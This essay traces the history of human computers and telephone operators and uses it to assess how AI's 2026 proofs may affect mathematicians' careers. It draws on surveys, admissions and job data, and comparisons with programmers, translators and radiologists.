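In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony began a table of some 200,000 logarithms, each to at least fourteen decimal places, to advertise the new metric system. Such a table lets a person multiply two numbers by looking up their logarithms, adding them and finding the number whose logarithm is the sum. The historian Lorraine Daston recounts in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* that Prony had read Adam Smith on how pin-makers split their work into small steps, and decided to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins".

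Gaspard de Prony divided his staff into three grades. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight "algebraicists" turned the formulas into numbers that other people could work with. In the lowest grade, seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic did the sums and filled seventeen large volumes by hand.

The division of labor worked because the method of differences reduces calculating a table to addition. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, which rise by 2 each time. Someone who knows only this can continue the table by adding 2 to 9 to get 11, then 11 to 25 to get 36. Logarithms do not follow such a simple rule, but a rule of this kind comes close enough over a short stretch of the table.

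Prony noticed that the least intelligent workers made the fewest mistakes. The English mathematician Charles Babbage concluded that a machine could replace them, and in 1824 he got money from the British government to build one. He never finished it. The Science Museum in London completed his engine in 1991, and it worked, according to Communications of the ACM's *Be Careful What You Wish For*. Nobody ever published Prony's tables in full, and few people used them.

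### Computers at home and in offices

Most computers before the twentieth century worked very differently from Prony's. From 1767 Britain's Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, produced the *Nautical Almanac*, a book of tables for navigators, by sending printed forms to people who did the calculations at home. One computer worked out a whole month of the moon's positions or of tides, an "anti-computer" guarded against errors, and a third person compared the results.

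William Dunkin, a former miner, computed for the almanac at home in Truro until it moved its computing to a London office in 1831. He was the only home computer who moved with it, and for the rest of his life he regretted losing his independence. His son Edwin started at the Greenwich observatory in 1838, aged seventeen, and on his first day he worked from eight in the morning until eight at night. Many teenage computers soon left, but for at least a few people the job was a way into science. Edwin Dunkin became president of the Royal Astronomical Society.

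### Adding machines and punched cards

The first reliable calculating machine, the Arithmometer, dates from 1820 but had sold only about 500 units by 1865. By 1910 some 18,000 were in use, mostly in places like insurance offices. Scientists were slower to adopt them. According to a 1933 survey of calculating machines, scientists still mostly calculated in their heads, with pen, paper and printed tables.

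The *Nautical Almanac* was then switching to machines. Its superintendent, Leslie Comrie, had bought a Burroughs adding machine and wanted to lease a Hollerith machine, which added up numbers punched into cards. In 1928 he estimated that using it to calculate the moon's positions would cost £607, including the wages of the "girls" who punched the cards, against £500 a year by the old method. The staff would punch twelve million figures onto 300,000 cards instead of adding up 10,000 columns taken from seven tables. Comrie promised that the speed and accuracy would justify the expense later.

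The machines took over adding and multiplying, but people still had to prepare the work, enter the numbers and check the results. Comrie used to ask one man, W. F. Doaken, to "Do the Moon Transit", and got the finished table four or five months later. With machines, he divided the job among six or seven people and wrote more than a hundred sets of instructions for them. Preparation accounted for up to 30% of the work. Daston concludes that the machines initially raised the number of workers, the cost and the mental effort.

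Eventually the new methods were at least 20% cheaper than the old ones, partly because of lower wages. Comrie stopped giving work to the retired staff, clergymen and teachers who had calculated at home, and the office hired about half a dozen unmarried women on low pay to run the machines. So some human computers lost their income because their employer could pay other people less to do a simplified version of the job, well before any machine could do all of it.

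### Two large American offices

The Mathematical Tables Project, then the biggest computing organisation in the world, hardly used machines. It opened in New York in 1938 as part of the government's relief programme for the unemployed, and had about 450 staff at its peak, according to NIST's *Prehistory*. Gertrude Blanch, who had a doctorate in mathematics but could not find work as a mathematician, led the planning. Her committee broke each calculation into steps on worksheets, much as Prony's algebraicists had done.

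Most of the staff only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two people divided. Many did not understand negative numbers, so they wrote positive numbers in black and negative numbers in red. According to a sign on the wall, black plus black made black and red plus red made red. Anyone who had to add black to red passed the sheet to another group. The staff produced 37 volumes of tables. The relief agency ended its support in early 1943, and the Navy kept a smaller project going after the war.

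The computers at the Langley laboratory in Virginia did more varied work for the agency that became NASA. Five women formed the first pool in 1935, and by 1946 the department had trained about 400 (McLennan and Gainer, *When the Computer Wore a Skirt*, 2012). Most had at least a bachelor's degree. They read pressure measurements from photographs of wind-tunnel instruments, ran the calculations with slide rules and desk machines, and plotted the results. Langley's engineers had previously done this work themselves. According to a 1942 report, a computer did more in a morning than an engineer alone could finish in a day.

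The laboratory paid a junior computer $1,440 a year and often hired men with similar qualifications as junior engineers at $2,600. Computing was still a good job for a woman at the time. Rowena Becker had earned $550 a year as a teacher before she joined in 1942. Langley also recruited Black women with degrees and put them in a segregated section, West Area Computing, which Dorothy Vaughan ran from the late 1940s.

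### How the job ended

The war required more arithmetic than people could do. To aim a new gun, soldiers needed a firing table with about 3,000 entries. A human computer took one or two days to calculate each entry, so a team of 200 would have needed three to six working weeks for each table. The US Army paid engineers at the University of Pennsylvania to build an electronic machine, ENIAC, to do the calculations. They finished it in late 1945, too late to help with the war.

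The army's computers in Pennsylvania were young women. Light's *When Computers Were Women* puts their number at nearly 200, while APS's *December 1945* counts fewer than a hundred at the university. Six of them became ENIAC's first programmers. So only about 3% to 6% of the group moved straight to the machine that was replacing them, though others may have learned to program later.

Electronic computers ended the trade by doing the arithmetic and by making its main product, mathematical tables, unnecessary. In the 1950s computers made tables so easy to produce that publishers brought out more than in any earlier decade. But anyone with a computer could calculate a value when they needed it, and by the end of the decade most big universities and research institutions had one. New tables dwindled to very few over the next twenty years, and pocket calculators replaced school tables in the 1970s.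 According to Communications of the ACM, the table-makers had badly wanted a digital computer, and it made them obsolete within a decade.

The boom of the 1950s should make mathematicians uncomfortable. Anyone counting published tables would have thought human computing had never been healthier. A flood of new theorems in 2026 and 2027 would likewise be little guide to how many mathematicians will have jobs in 2040, especially if users can get a proof on request instead of looking for one in a journal.

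Langley changed more slowly. It acquired its first electronic computer in 1947 and set up a programming group for it, led by Sara Bullock, who had been a human computer. Langley was still hiring people as computers in 1967, when Christine Darden, who had studied programming at college, took such a job. After five years of computing and programming without promotion, she moved into research on sonic booms and became an engineer. McLennan and Gainer cover the work of Langley's human computers into the 1970s, and another NASA page covers it into the 1980s.

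When NASA replaced the older agency in 1958, it abolished the segregated units. NASA's *Dorothy J. Vaughan* records that Vaughan joined a new integrated division for electronic computing, became an expert in the programming language FORTRAN and retired in 1971 after 28 years. Many of her former staff joined the same division. After losing her management post, she asked for another but never got one, according to a NASA biography.

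The NASA histories name many women who stayed but give no count of those who left, and the women who stayed are easier to trace. Unlike most human computers, the women at Langley also had degrees, permanent jobs and an employer whose need for calculation was growing fast. The New Yorkers who added black numbers to black numbers had much less to offer a programming office, and the clergymen who had calculated for the *Nautical Almanac* lost the work before there were machines to program.

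### An occupation and a field

On one reading of this history, the skill of calculation lost its prestige when the occupation disappeared. The Christian Science Monitor's *Before computers, there were these humans*, another review of Grier's book, describes workers who ground out logarithms the way others made pins, and who "quickly disappeared" in the mid-twentieth century. Daston adds that mental calculation has almost vanished even from schools.

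Calculation lost its prestige long before human computers lost their jobs. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, people took a child's talent for arithmetic as an early sign of mathematical genius, as with Euler and Gauss. By the end of the nineteenth century, people who could calculate at great speed were performing in vaudeville shows. The psychologist Alfred Binet tested two of them in the 1890s and compared one with cashiers from a Paris department store, the best of whom beat him at multiplying small numbers. Yet employers kept hiring more human computers for another half-century. So if proving theorems loses prestige, mathematicians' jobs need not disappear soon after.

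The other reading appeared in 2018, in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*, which argues that digital computers did not make mathematicians obsolete and that "human jobs weren't lost—they multiplied". It points out that NASA's programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists "far outnumber" its human computers of the 1960s. On this account, each increase in computing power made new kinds of problems worth attempting, and people had to work out how to approach them.

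The article gives no figures for either group. The claim is plausible, since Langley's computers numbered in the hundreds and NASA now relies on software for nearly everything. But the comparison is between different people doing different jobs, so a human computer who left in 1960 did not benefit when NASA hired a programmer in 1990.

Both readings can be true, because the first is about an occupation and the second is about a field. An occupation is a set of tasks that people are paid to do under one title, while a field is a set of problems that people work on with whatever tools they have. Thousands of people once worked as computers and now nobody does, but the field of computation kept growing.

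Machines took over the kind of work done by the lowest of Prony's three grades. The middle grade, who broke formulas into steps that others could follow, were doing something close to programming, and Daston thinks historians should pay more attention to them. If a machine had done all the adding, about a dozen of Prony's roughly ninety staff would have kept their jobs. The organisation would then have needed seven or eight times as much calculation to employ as many people as before. Demand for calculation has since grown far more than that, though the workers in the lowest grade could not have relied on it.

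The 2018 writer also argues that people who can push back the boundary of hard problems "need never fear for lack of work", at least for now, because theorists have proved that some problems will always be hard or impossible for computers. This does not follow, because a problem that is too hard for any computer may be too hard for people too. AI can also now push back that boundary, as OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture showed.

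### What happened to telephone operators

No one seems to have followed a large sample of human computers through the change, but economists have done so for early telephone operators, who connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for American women, and AT&T, their main employer, was the country's largest. Dial telephones let customers place local calls themselves.

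Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that AT&T took nearly a century to automate telephone operators' work completely because almost everything else in the business depended on how operators did it. The number of operators in the industry rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, even after the conversion had begun, because the network was growing so quickly.

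Cities switched to dial at different times, often for accidental reasons. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to measure the effects of the switch in places with up to 100,000 people. They used family trees posted online to track women from one census to the next, since many had changed their names when they married. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that did not, and with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

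After a city switched, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50% to 80%. Ten years later, women who had been operators before the change were 8 percentage points less likely to hold the same job than if the city had not switched. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Former operators of all ages who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. These averages include many women who would have left the job anyway, so the loss was larger for those who wanted a career in it.

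The women who came after these operators did much better. The share of women aged 16 to 25 with jobs did not fall, and many who might have been operators became secretaries and waitresses instead. Operators' share of young women's jobs fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share of typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and that of waitresses by 0.8. The new jobs paid about 1% less on average. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before.

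Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the overall effect on employment was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way. The operator jobs that disappeared had employed only 0.7% of young women, so the estimate alone cannot rule out that all of those jobs were a net loss. The growth in other occupations makes that unlikely. In manufacturing cities and during the Depression, employers had less use for the young women whom the telephone company no longer hired, and recovery was weaker.

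In mathematics the burden would probably fall mostly on newcomers, because tenure protects professors, whereas AT&T could dismiss experienced operators. Young women in the 1930s found other work quickly, partly because becoming an operator did not require years of graduate study. Someone who has spent six years preparing for a research career loses more by changing course, though a student who has not yet started loses little.

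### One task or all of them

Langley's engineers did their own arithmetic until 1935, when they handed it to the women in the computing pool. Machines later took it over. The engineers lost a chore and kept the rest of their job, but the human computers lost most of theirs because it was mostly arithmetic. Mathematicians will be in the engineers' position if machines take over only the proving of theorems, and in the human computers' position if machines also choose the questions, find the definitions and explain the answers.

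In 2026 they are somewhere in between. People still set up the work and check the results, as Comrie's staff did. But Comrie's machines needed an attentive person at every step, while Alpöge could leave much of the Riemann proof to Claude. The speed of the change also matters. Langley's computers had more than twenty years between the arrival of the first electronic machine and the end of their occupation, long enough to learn FORTRAN and reach retirement.

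Women such as Vaughan and Bullock became programmers because the new machines could not write their own instructions. A system that does all of mathematics could also direct itself, so mathematicians would not have the same route to new work.

Mathematicians do have one advantage over the human computers. Some people want human beings to understand mathematics, whereas the army wanted firing tables only so that its guns would hit their targets. In 2026, Terence Tao told a worried audience that mathematicians must ask why they do mathematics at all before they can work out their future role, according to Scientific American.

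If that advantage does not earn mathematicians a salary, they would have to find work in another industry, as the next generation of would-be telephone operators did. Those women could become secretaries and waitresses because a dial exchange could only connect calls. A machine that can do everything a mathematician does can probably do much of a secretary's job too.

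## What mathematicians and their employers have done so far

Doctoral students and postdocs have the most to lose if universities stop hiring mathematicians. In the autumn of 2026, three of them asked their peers what they now expected.

### A questionnaire that spread from MIT

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT, published the results of their survey in "Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math" on 29 October 2026. According to DeepTech, they had planned to survey only their own department and then write it a letter about AI. In the end, 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, mostly American, responded anonymously. Almost all of them did so before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October, so they were reacting to the summer's proofs and to Navier–Stokes, while the Riemann hypothesis was still open.

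About 70% of survey respondents said the probability that they would stay in academic mathematics had fallen "over the last couple of months", and 9% said it had risen, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*. About 76% thought AI would make a tenure-track post harder to get, while 7% thought it would make one easier to get. Most (77%) felt less motivated to do research, and 10% felt more motivated. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* adds that 81% had at least considered changing their plans because of AI, and 8% had decided to.

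Most of those who use AI in their research dislike it, but more than 60% pay for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on the top version of ChatGPT on a student's or postdoc's income. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind.

The 268 respondents were not chosen at random. The United States awards about 2,000 doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics, and each takes about six years, so it has at least 12,000 doctoral students in these fields. The respondents are about 2% of them. People who worry about AI had more reason to fill in a form about it, so the true share of pessimists could be much lower, and the survey's write-up states that the sample is not representative. In late July a reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students, and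 was surprised that many were optimistic, though this sample was even smaller and also not random.

The 70% also includes both people whose chance of staying slipped from 80% to 75% and people who have nearly given up. The 8% who had decided to change course are a better guide to how many will leave, though that figure is probably too high as well, because the form attracts worried people. The survey is good evidence that the worry had reached dozens of departments by early October. A second round, with the same questions put to the same people, would be needed to show whether they acted on it.

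More than half of the young mathematicians surveyed said they would rather leave than do research that consisted only of digesting AI's proofs. Yet they said they had chosen mathematics more to understand a field deeply, and to create or appreciate beauty, than to solve problems. These answers are consistent if people think they come to understand something by searching for it. One respondent compared a machine's proof to a sound bridge between two peaks, where a walker who has never touched the rock in the valley will not know why the bridge had to be there. Funders who offer to pay for understanding may therefore attract few people unless the job also leaves them something to work out for themselves.

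### Moves to the companies

Some well-known mathematicians have already left universities. At the ceremony where he received his Fields Medal, Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession*. Ken Ono joined the start-up Axiom Math. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he told some 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession "that might not even exist". The audience was angry, Quanta Magazine reports, and he could not finish a slide without more questions. Other professors can keep their university posts and work a few hours a week for companies, which have offered them $185 an hour or more to help train models and have commissioned explanatory texts.

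This is weak evidence about ordinary jobs, because companies want people who are already eminent. Each departure helps a younger mathematician if the university refills the post, but otherwise the profession loses a job.

In early August OpenAI invited about 40 people to its San Francisco offices for a one-day meeting on what would be left for mathematicians to do. Tsimerman, who helped to organise it, said that mathematicians had no consensus about what they wanted and that the point was to talk. Litt presented his worst case there. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, described other possibilities. AI might help hundreds of people work on one problem together, as software engineers do, or mathematicians might pool enormous resources, as physicists do for particle accelerators. Mathematicians might also become something like museum curators, choosing among the machines' discoveries.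 The first two could employ a lot of people if somebody paid for the projects, but the third would probably employ few, as museums have few curators.

In October the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic. It will pay for workshops, for checking results produced with AI and for drawing up professional norms. Commenters on Tao's blog objected that the money would cover only a few dozen two-year postdoctoral posts, and that most of it would be spent on making sense of the companies' output. The $15 million is about 1% of what American four-year institutions spend each year on salaries for tenured and tenure-track mathematicians.

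Departments have been slower. More than half of the survey's respondents gave their own department a failing mark for its response to AI. On 17 and 18 September, 24 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss doctoral programmes (CMSA, *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI*, 2026). According to D'Agostino's *It Is a Small Math Program* (2026), their report recommends that students learn to explain their work to other mathematicians and to the public, and that programmes make this a formal degree requirement. A few programmes, such as Duke's, already train their students to teach and observe their teaching.

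### Fewer doctoral places

Doctoral admissions across all subjects at 55 American research universities were 15% lower for autumn 2026 than a year before, according to a survey by the Association of American Universities cited in 封面新闻's Chinese news report *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* (2026). *Ph.D. Admissions Down 15% Over Past Year Amid Drop in International Applications* (LaChance, 2026) reports that applications from American students rose by 3%, while those from abroad fell by 21%. The 2026 proofs cannot explain the drop, because students apply in the winter, departments usually make their offers by April, and the first of the year's famous AI results came in May. Money and visas are much more likely causes.

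George Washington University stopped admitting students to five doctoral programmes, including mathematics, for 2026–27 to keep its funding promises to current students. Its mathematics department says it will offer fully funded places again for autumn 2027.

Dartmouth College is a harder case. On 6 November its mathematicians learned that the college would admit no doctoral students in mathematics for 2027–28. It usually admits seven to nine a year. The application deadline was more than five weeks away, and the college will not read the applications it had already received. The official reason is a review of the department, and the college has not said when the review will end or when admissions will resume. Current students keep their funding.

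The college is also trying to cut $50 million from its spending, D'Agostino writes. An anonymous Dartmouth mathematics professor estimates that training one doctoral student for five years costs at least $500,000. On that figure, skipping one intake of seven to nine students saves $3.5 million to $4.5 million over five years, before the cost of replacing their teaching. The professor put two other causes first, the decline in federal support for theoretical research and the college's decision to invest in interdisciplinary work and in AI. But the professor said managers also ask why a university should keep a traditional mathematics doctorate when AI is advancing so fast. So AI probably played some part in the pause, both because the college is investing in it and because its progress makes managers question the value of the doctorate.

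### Posts for 2027

Universities were still advertising mathematics jobs in the autumn. JBHE's *Mathematics Jobs* lists a tenure-track post and several fellowships at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 2027–28, and a faculty post at Berkeley. NAM's *job announcements* (2026) include an assistant professorship at Boston University, at $120,000 to $140,000, for a specialist in dynamical systems or partial differential equations. That advertisement went up seven weeks after AI had solved the most famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which are partial differential equations. The university had not yet given the post final approval.

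The University of Nebraska–Lincoln is advertising a three-year postdoc starting in August 2027, funded by a National Science Foundation grant (University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Job Openings*). The postdoc will teach two courses a year and run a research seminar. One respondent to the MIT survey asked whether a university manager would choose a postdoc at $40,000 a year or $2,000 of AI for a professor. The Nebraska job suggests the choice is less obvious than it sounds, because the AI would not teach the two courses.

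These advertisements cannot show whether the total has fallen, and a fall alone would not prove much, because departments were replacing permanent jobs with temporary ones long before machines could prove theorems that mattered to them. American mathematics departments recruited for 1,128 tenure-track posts in 2003–04 and for 22% fewer ten years later, while posts off the tenure track rose by 45% (AMS's *2014 Annual Survey*). In the five years to 2018–19, the tenure-track count ranged from 791 to 849, according to Jahan and colleagues. The largest year-to-year change was a fall of 6.5%.

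Advertised academic jobs have also declined in other subjects. Deal (2026), in *Job market update, fall 2026*, counted the professor-track jobs advertised on the main mailing list for linguists between 1 July and 15 November. The total was the third-lowest on record for the start of an academic year, slightly better than in 2025, after a decade of decline. Political science averaged three fewer advertised jobs a month in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and eleven fewer than in 2024, though May and June had more than the same months of 2025 (APSA's *2026 6 Month eJobs Report* (2026)).

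The shared causes include several changes in 2025 that the American Economic Association reported to its members (AEA 2025): a higher tax on rich universities' endowments, cuts and suspensions of government grants, lower payments for overheads, and trouble with student visas. Speakers at a summit that summer said the withdrawal of federal money was already shrinking the intake of young scientists, according to the National Academies' *Reimagining STEMM Graduate Education and Postdoctoral Career Development* (2025). Pure mathematics relies on federal grants, so it was exposed to these changes before AI became part of the debate. Kratsios's plan for federal research cannot affect budgets before 2028.

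Comparing mathematics with subjects in which machines have not settled the famous problems, such as linguistics, would help separate AI's effect on jobs from that of general cuts. If mathematics loses posts no faster than linguistics does, the general cuts are enough to explain its losses. The comparison probably understates AI's effect, though, because universities that move money into AI take it from linguists too. In *Navigating the AI Crisis*, a guide for students, Aougab (2026) expects the administration's plans to draw still more money from universities into private AI development.

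### Running out of mathematicians

A profession can shrink because nobody wants to join it, as well as because employers stop paying for its work. *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, an essay critical of AI in mathematics, lists among its concerns that early-career mathematicians "will leave en masse in the next 5 years". Aougab says that without young people mathematics by definition has no future, and complains that senior colleagues who imagine the end of the profession rarely consider young mathematicians.

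In the model by Babasola and colleagues, a shortage begins when universities have fewer candidates than vacancies. Perhaps 485 tenured and tenure-track posts at American four-year institutions fall vacant each year. About half of the 2,000 or so new doctors go on to a postdoc or an academic job, which leaves perhaps 1,000 candidates. More than half of them would have to leave before posts went unfilled, and candidates from abroad would raise that number further. There would be a shortage if the survey were representative and everyone in its 70% left, but if only the 8% left, the effect on departments would be barely noticeable.

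Shortages also tend to correct themselves. When fewer students compete for posts, each has a better chance of getting one, and universities can offer more money, which should attract others. But this works only if students believe the posts will last, so a gloomy forecast can put them off even when funders are willing to pay.

Who leaves matters as well as how many, because those with the best offers elsewhere will probably go first. A department with two new students instead of eight cannot fill a graduate course, and the empty seats give the dean a reason to pause admissions, which discourages the next applicants. Mathematicians abandoned foliation theory once people believed it was finished. Romero adds that those who leave mathematics now will not be there to teach anyone who wants to come back.

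The decline would still be slow. If American universities stopped hiring, half of their tenured and tenure-track mathematicians would still have their jobs fifteen years later, assuming thirty-year careers. A government that changed its mind in 2035 would find people to teach a new generation, but one that waited until 2050 might not.

Departments also use doctoral students as cheap instructors for crowded introductory courses, as D'Agostino points out. If they lost those students, they would have to hire lecturers instead, so the number of paid mathematicians could hold steady for a while as the number of researchers fell.

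### What to look for by 2029

Two of the obvious statistics will be of little use. The number of doctorates awarded in 2029 will mostly reflect decisions students made around 2023, and the number of tenured professors will barely change.

Doctoral applications from American students will react sooner and are not affected by visa problems. They rose by 3% across all subjects for 2026, so a clear fall in mathematics alone for 2027 and 2028 would suggest that students were acting on the mood in the survey. Comparing applications with the number of funded places and posts would show whether students are turning away from mathematics or employers are cutting back.

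Tenure-track advertisements are the best measure of demand. A fall of more than about 7% in a single year would be larger than any between 2014 and 2019, and it would suggest that AI was the cause if advertisements in linguistics and political science did not fall as far. The American Mathematical Society's count is too slow to show this promptly, as the 2018–19 figures came out in 2022. Someone could instead count mathematics advertisements between the same two dates each autumn, as Deal does for linguistics. The 2026 season may not show much, since many universities will have planned their posts before the summer's results.

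The share of new mathematics PhDs who go on to a postdoc, about a third in 2024, should also change quickly, because universities can cut short-term contracts first. The government's count of college mathematics teachers, which includes lecturers without tenure, was just under 48,000 in 2025. It is a measure of whether teaching still funds the profession. If it falls by several thousand by 2029 while enrolments in other subjects hold up, students have probably stopped taking calculus courses taught by people.

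Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol, who has been publishing mathematicians' answers to open-ended questions, says that others are planning a proper survey of opinion with help from social scientists (Hagen (2026), in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*). One reader asked him for charts that break opinions down by career stage and employment status, which would show whether mathematicians with permanent jobs are as worried as those without.

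## How far mathematics predicts other knowledge work

In less than a year, machines went from struggling with research problems in mathematics to settling the most famous ones. Other knowledge work, meaning work whose main product is information, judgement or text, may be next. The proofs are too recent to have had much effect on mathematicians' jobs, but there are figures on what happened to programmers, translators and radiologists, who have worked alongside capable machines for longer.

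### Why machines reached mathematics early

Five features made mathematics easy for machines:

- A program can check the output.
- Nearly all the material is text, which is what language models learn from.
- The work involves nothing physical.
- Pure research has no client to interview, persuade or reassure.
- Nobody can sue over a wrong proof.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds, goes faster when answers are easy to check. Margaret Harris (2025) reports in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?* that Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected proof assistants to replace the people who mark a model's attempts at mathematics. Easy checking also helps whoever uses the answer.

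Mathematicians also have three protections that other knowledge workers may lack. As a group they cost little to employ, public money pays for many of them, and they teach. All the academic mathematicians in the United States cost perhaps $4–5 billion a year. The country's software developers, who number well over a million and have a median salary above $100,000, cost their employers more than $100 billion a year, so those employers would gain a lot by needing fewer of them.

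| Occupation | Can a program check the output? | Is it all text? | Client or liability? | Mathematicians' protections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | Yes, if the proof is in Lean | Yes | Neither, in pure research | All three |
| Programmers | Partly: tests catch many errors but not a badly chosen feature | Yes | Customers, but programmers rarely answer personally for faults | None: a huge wage bill, mostly private employers, no teaching |
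| Translators | No: someone must compare two languages | Mostly, though interpreters work with speech | Clients, often through an agency; liability matters for legal and medical texts | Low total cost only |
| Radiologists | Slowly: a biopsy or a later scan shows who was right | No: images, and some do procedures on patients | Both: doctors rely on the report, and patients can sue | Public insurance pays for many scans, but radiologists are expensive |
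| Lawyers | Rarely: a court may rule years later, or never | Mostly, apart from hearings and negotiations | Both: a licensed lawyer answers for the advice | Few: mostly private clients and high fees |
| Accountants | Partly: totals must balance, but valuing an asset takes judgement | Mostly figures and documents | Both: an auditor signs the accounts | Few: mostly private clients |

If these features determined who loses work, programmers would be most at risk and radiologists least. The prediction about radiologists has been right so far.

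### Programmers

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer completed 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

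They could attribute only part of the increase to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using the tools, then compared it with colleagues' output in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The rest came from something else that affected the whole company, possibly including effects of AI that they could not measure. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, although the most productive people may simply have used the tools more.

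By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on its main AI tool, or about $10,000 a year. This was a small fraction of an engineer's salary, but developers were producing more code than their colleagues could read. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment throughout. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, though He and colleagues call this a coarse measure of quality.

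The company does not seem to have cut its programming staff. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while output per person doubled, so about 1.5 times as many people must have been submitting code, though some may have been managers who had rarely done so before. He and colleagues chose an unusually favourable case, a company that gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so few firms are likely to have gained more.

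Writing more code does not necessarily produce a proportional increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (recorded changes to code), but worked on 50% more projects and released 30% more finished versions.

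Demirer and colleagues say the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Below one, no amount of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

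A simplified version of their model has one stage, where code X and human effort H count equally:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With one unit each of code and human effort, output Y is 1. If code becomes free and unlimited, the X term vanishes and Y rises to 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Unlimited code therefore raises output by about 26%, and any further increase requires more human effort.

This bottleneck may loosen because models improve or because people stop reviewing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organisations on GitHub. Humans still reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it comes mostly from a few prolific people. Among accounts labelled "fleet operators",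 presumably people running many AI agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

Users have not shown much demand for the extra software either. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not risen in any of them. Their data exclude software that companies write for themselves, which is a large part of the industry.

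### Translators

Translators have done much worse than programmers, although the checking argument implies they should have been safer, since no program can certify a translation. The FT's *How AI has de-skilled translation* describes how agencies stopped paying freelancers to translate from scratch and now pay people to correct machine translations. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, said one big agency cut its rate from $5 per minute of video to $1.50. Per-word rates for a translator of legal and academic texts fell by about half.

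Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, called correcting machine translation two or three times harder than translating, because a careful checker has to examine both texts at once. Many experienced translators refuse the work, so less skilled people take it. Some companies have dropped the human check. Many young mathematicians in the MIT survey likewise said they would leave rather than only digest AI's proofs.

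Translators' share of American employment is now almost 20% below its peak, and their typical pay has fallen below the average for the whole economy. These figures leave out freelancers, who have probably suffered more. New translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

The decline began with much weaker machines. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became an app in 2010. Translator employment did worse where people used the app more. To test whether the app was the cause, they also used an instrumental variable, a source of variation in use that should not otherwise affect demand for translators, and got the same result. In an essay for Convoco, they estimate that about 28,000 more translator jobs would otherwise have been created between 2010 and 2023.

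They also note that the American translation industry grew from $33.5 billion to $37 billion between 2012 and 2021. That is about 10% growth, while prices rose by about 18%, so if the figures are not adjusted for inflation, the industry shrank in real terms. Demand for translation does not seem to have grown enough to make up for the lower price.

Noah Smith's argument that the United States will keep its mathematicians because they cost so little depends on who pays them. Low total cost did not protect translators. The country has fewer than 100,000 of them, and their combined wages are probably a few billion dollars, much like those of mathematicians. But thousands of customers each decide whether a human translation is worth the extra money, and many would rather save it. No government or university decides whether to keep translators as a group.

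### Radiologists

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because within five or ten years AI would read scans better than they did. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10%. They earned $571,000 on average in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis.

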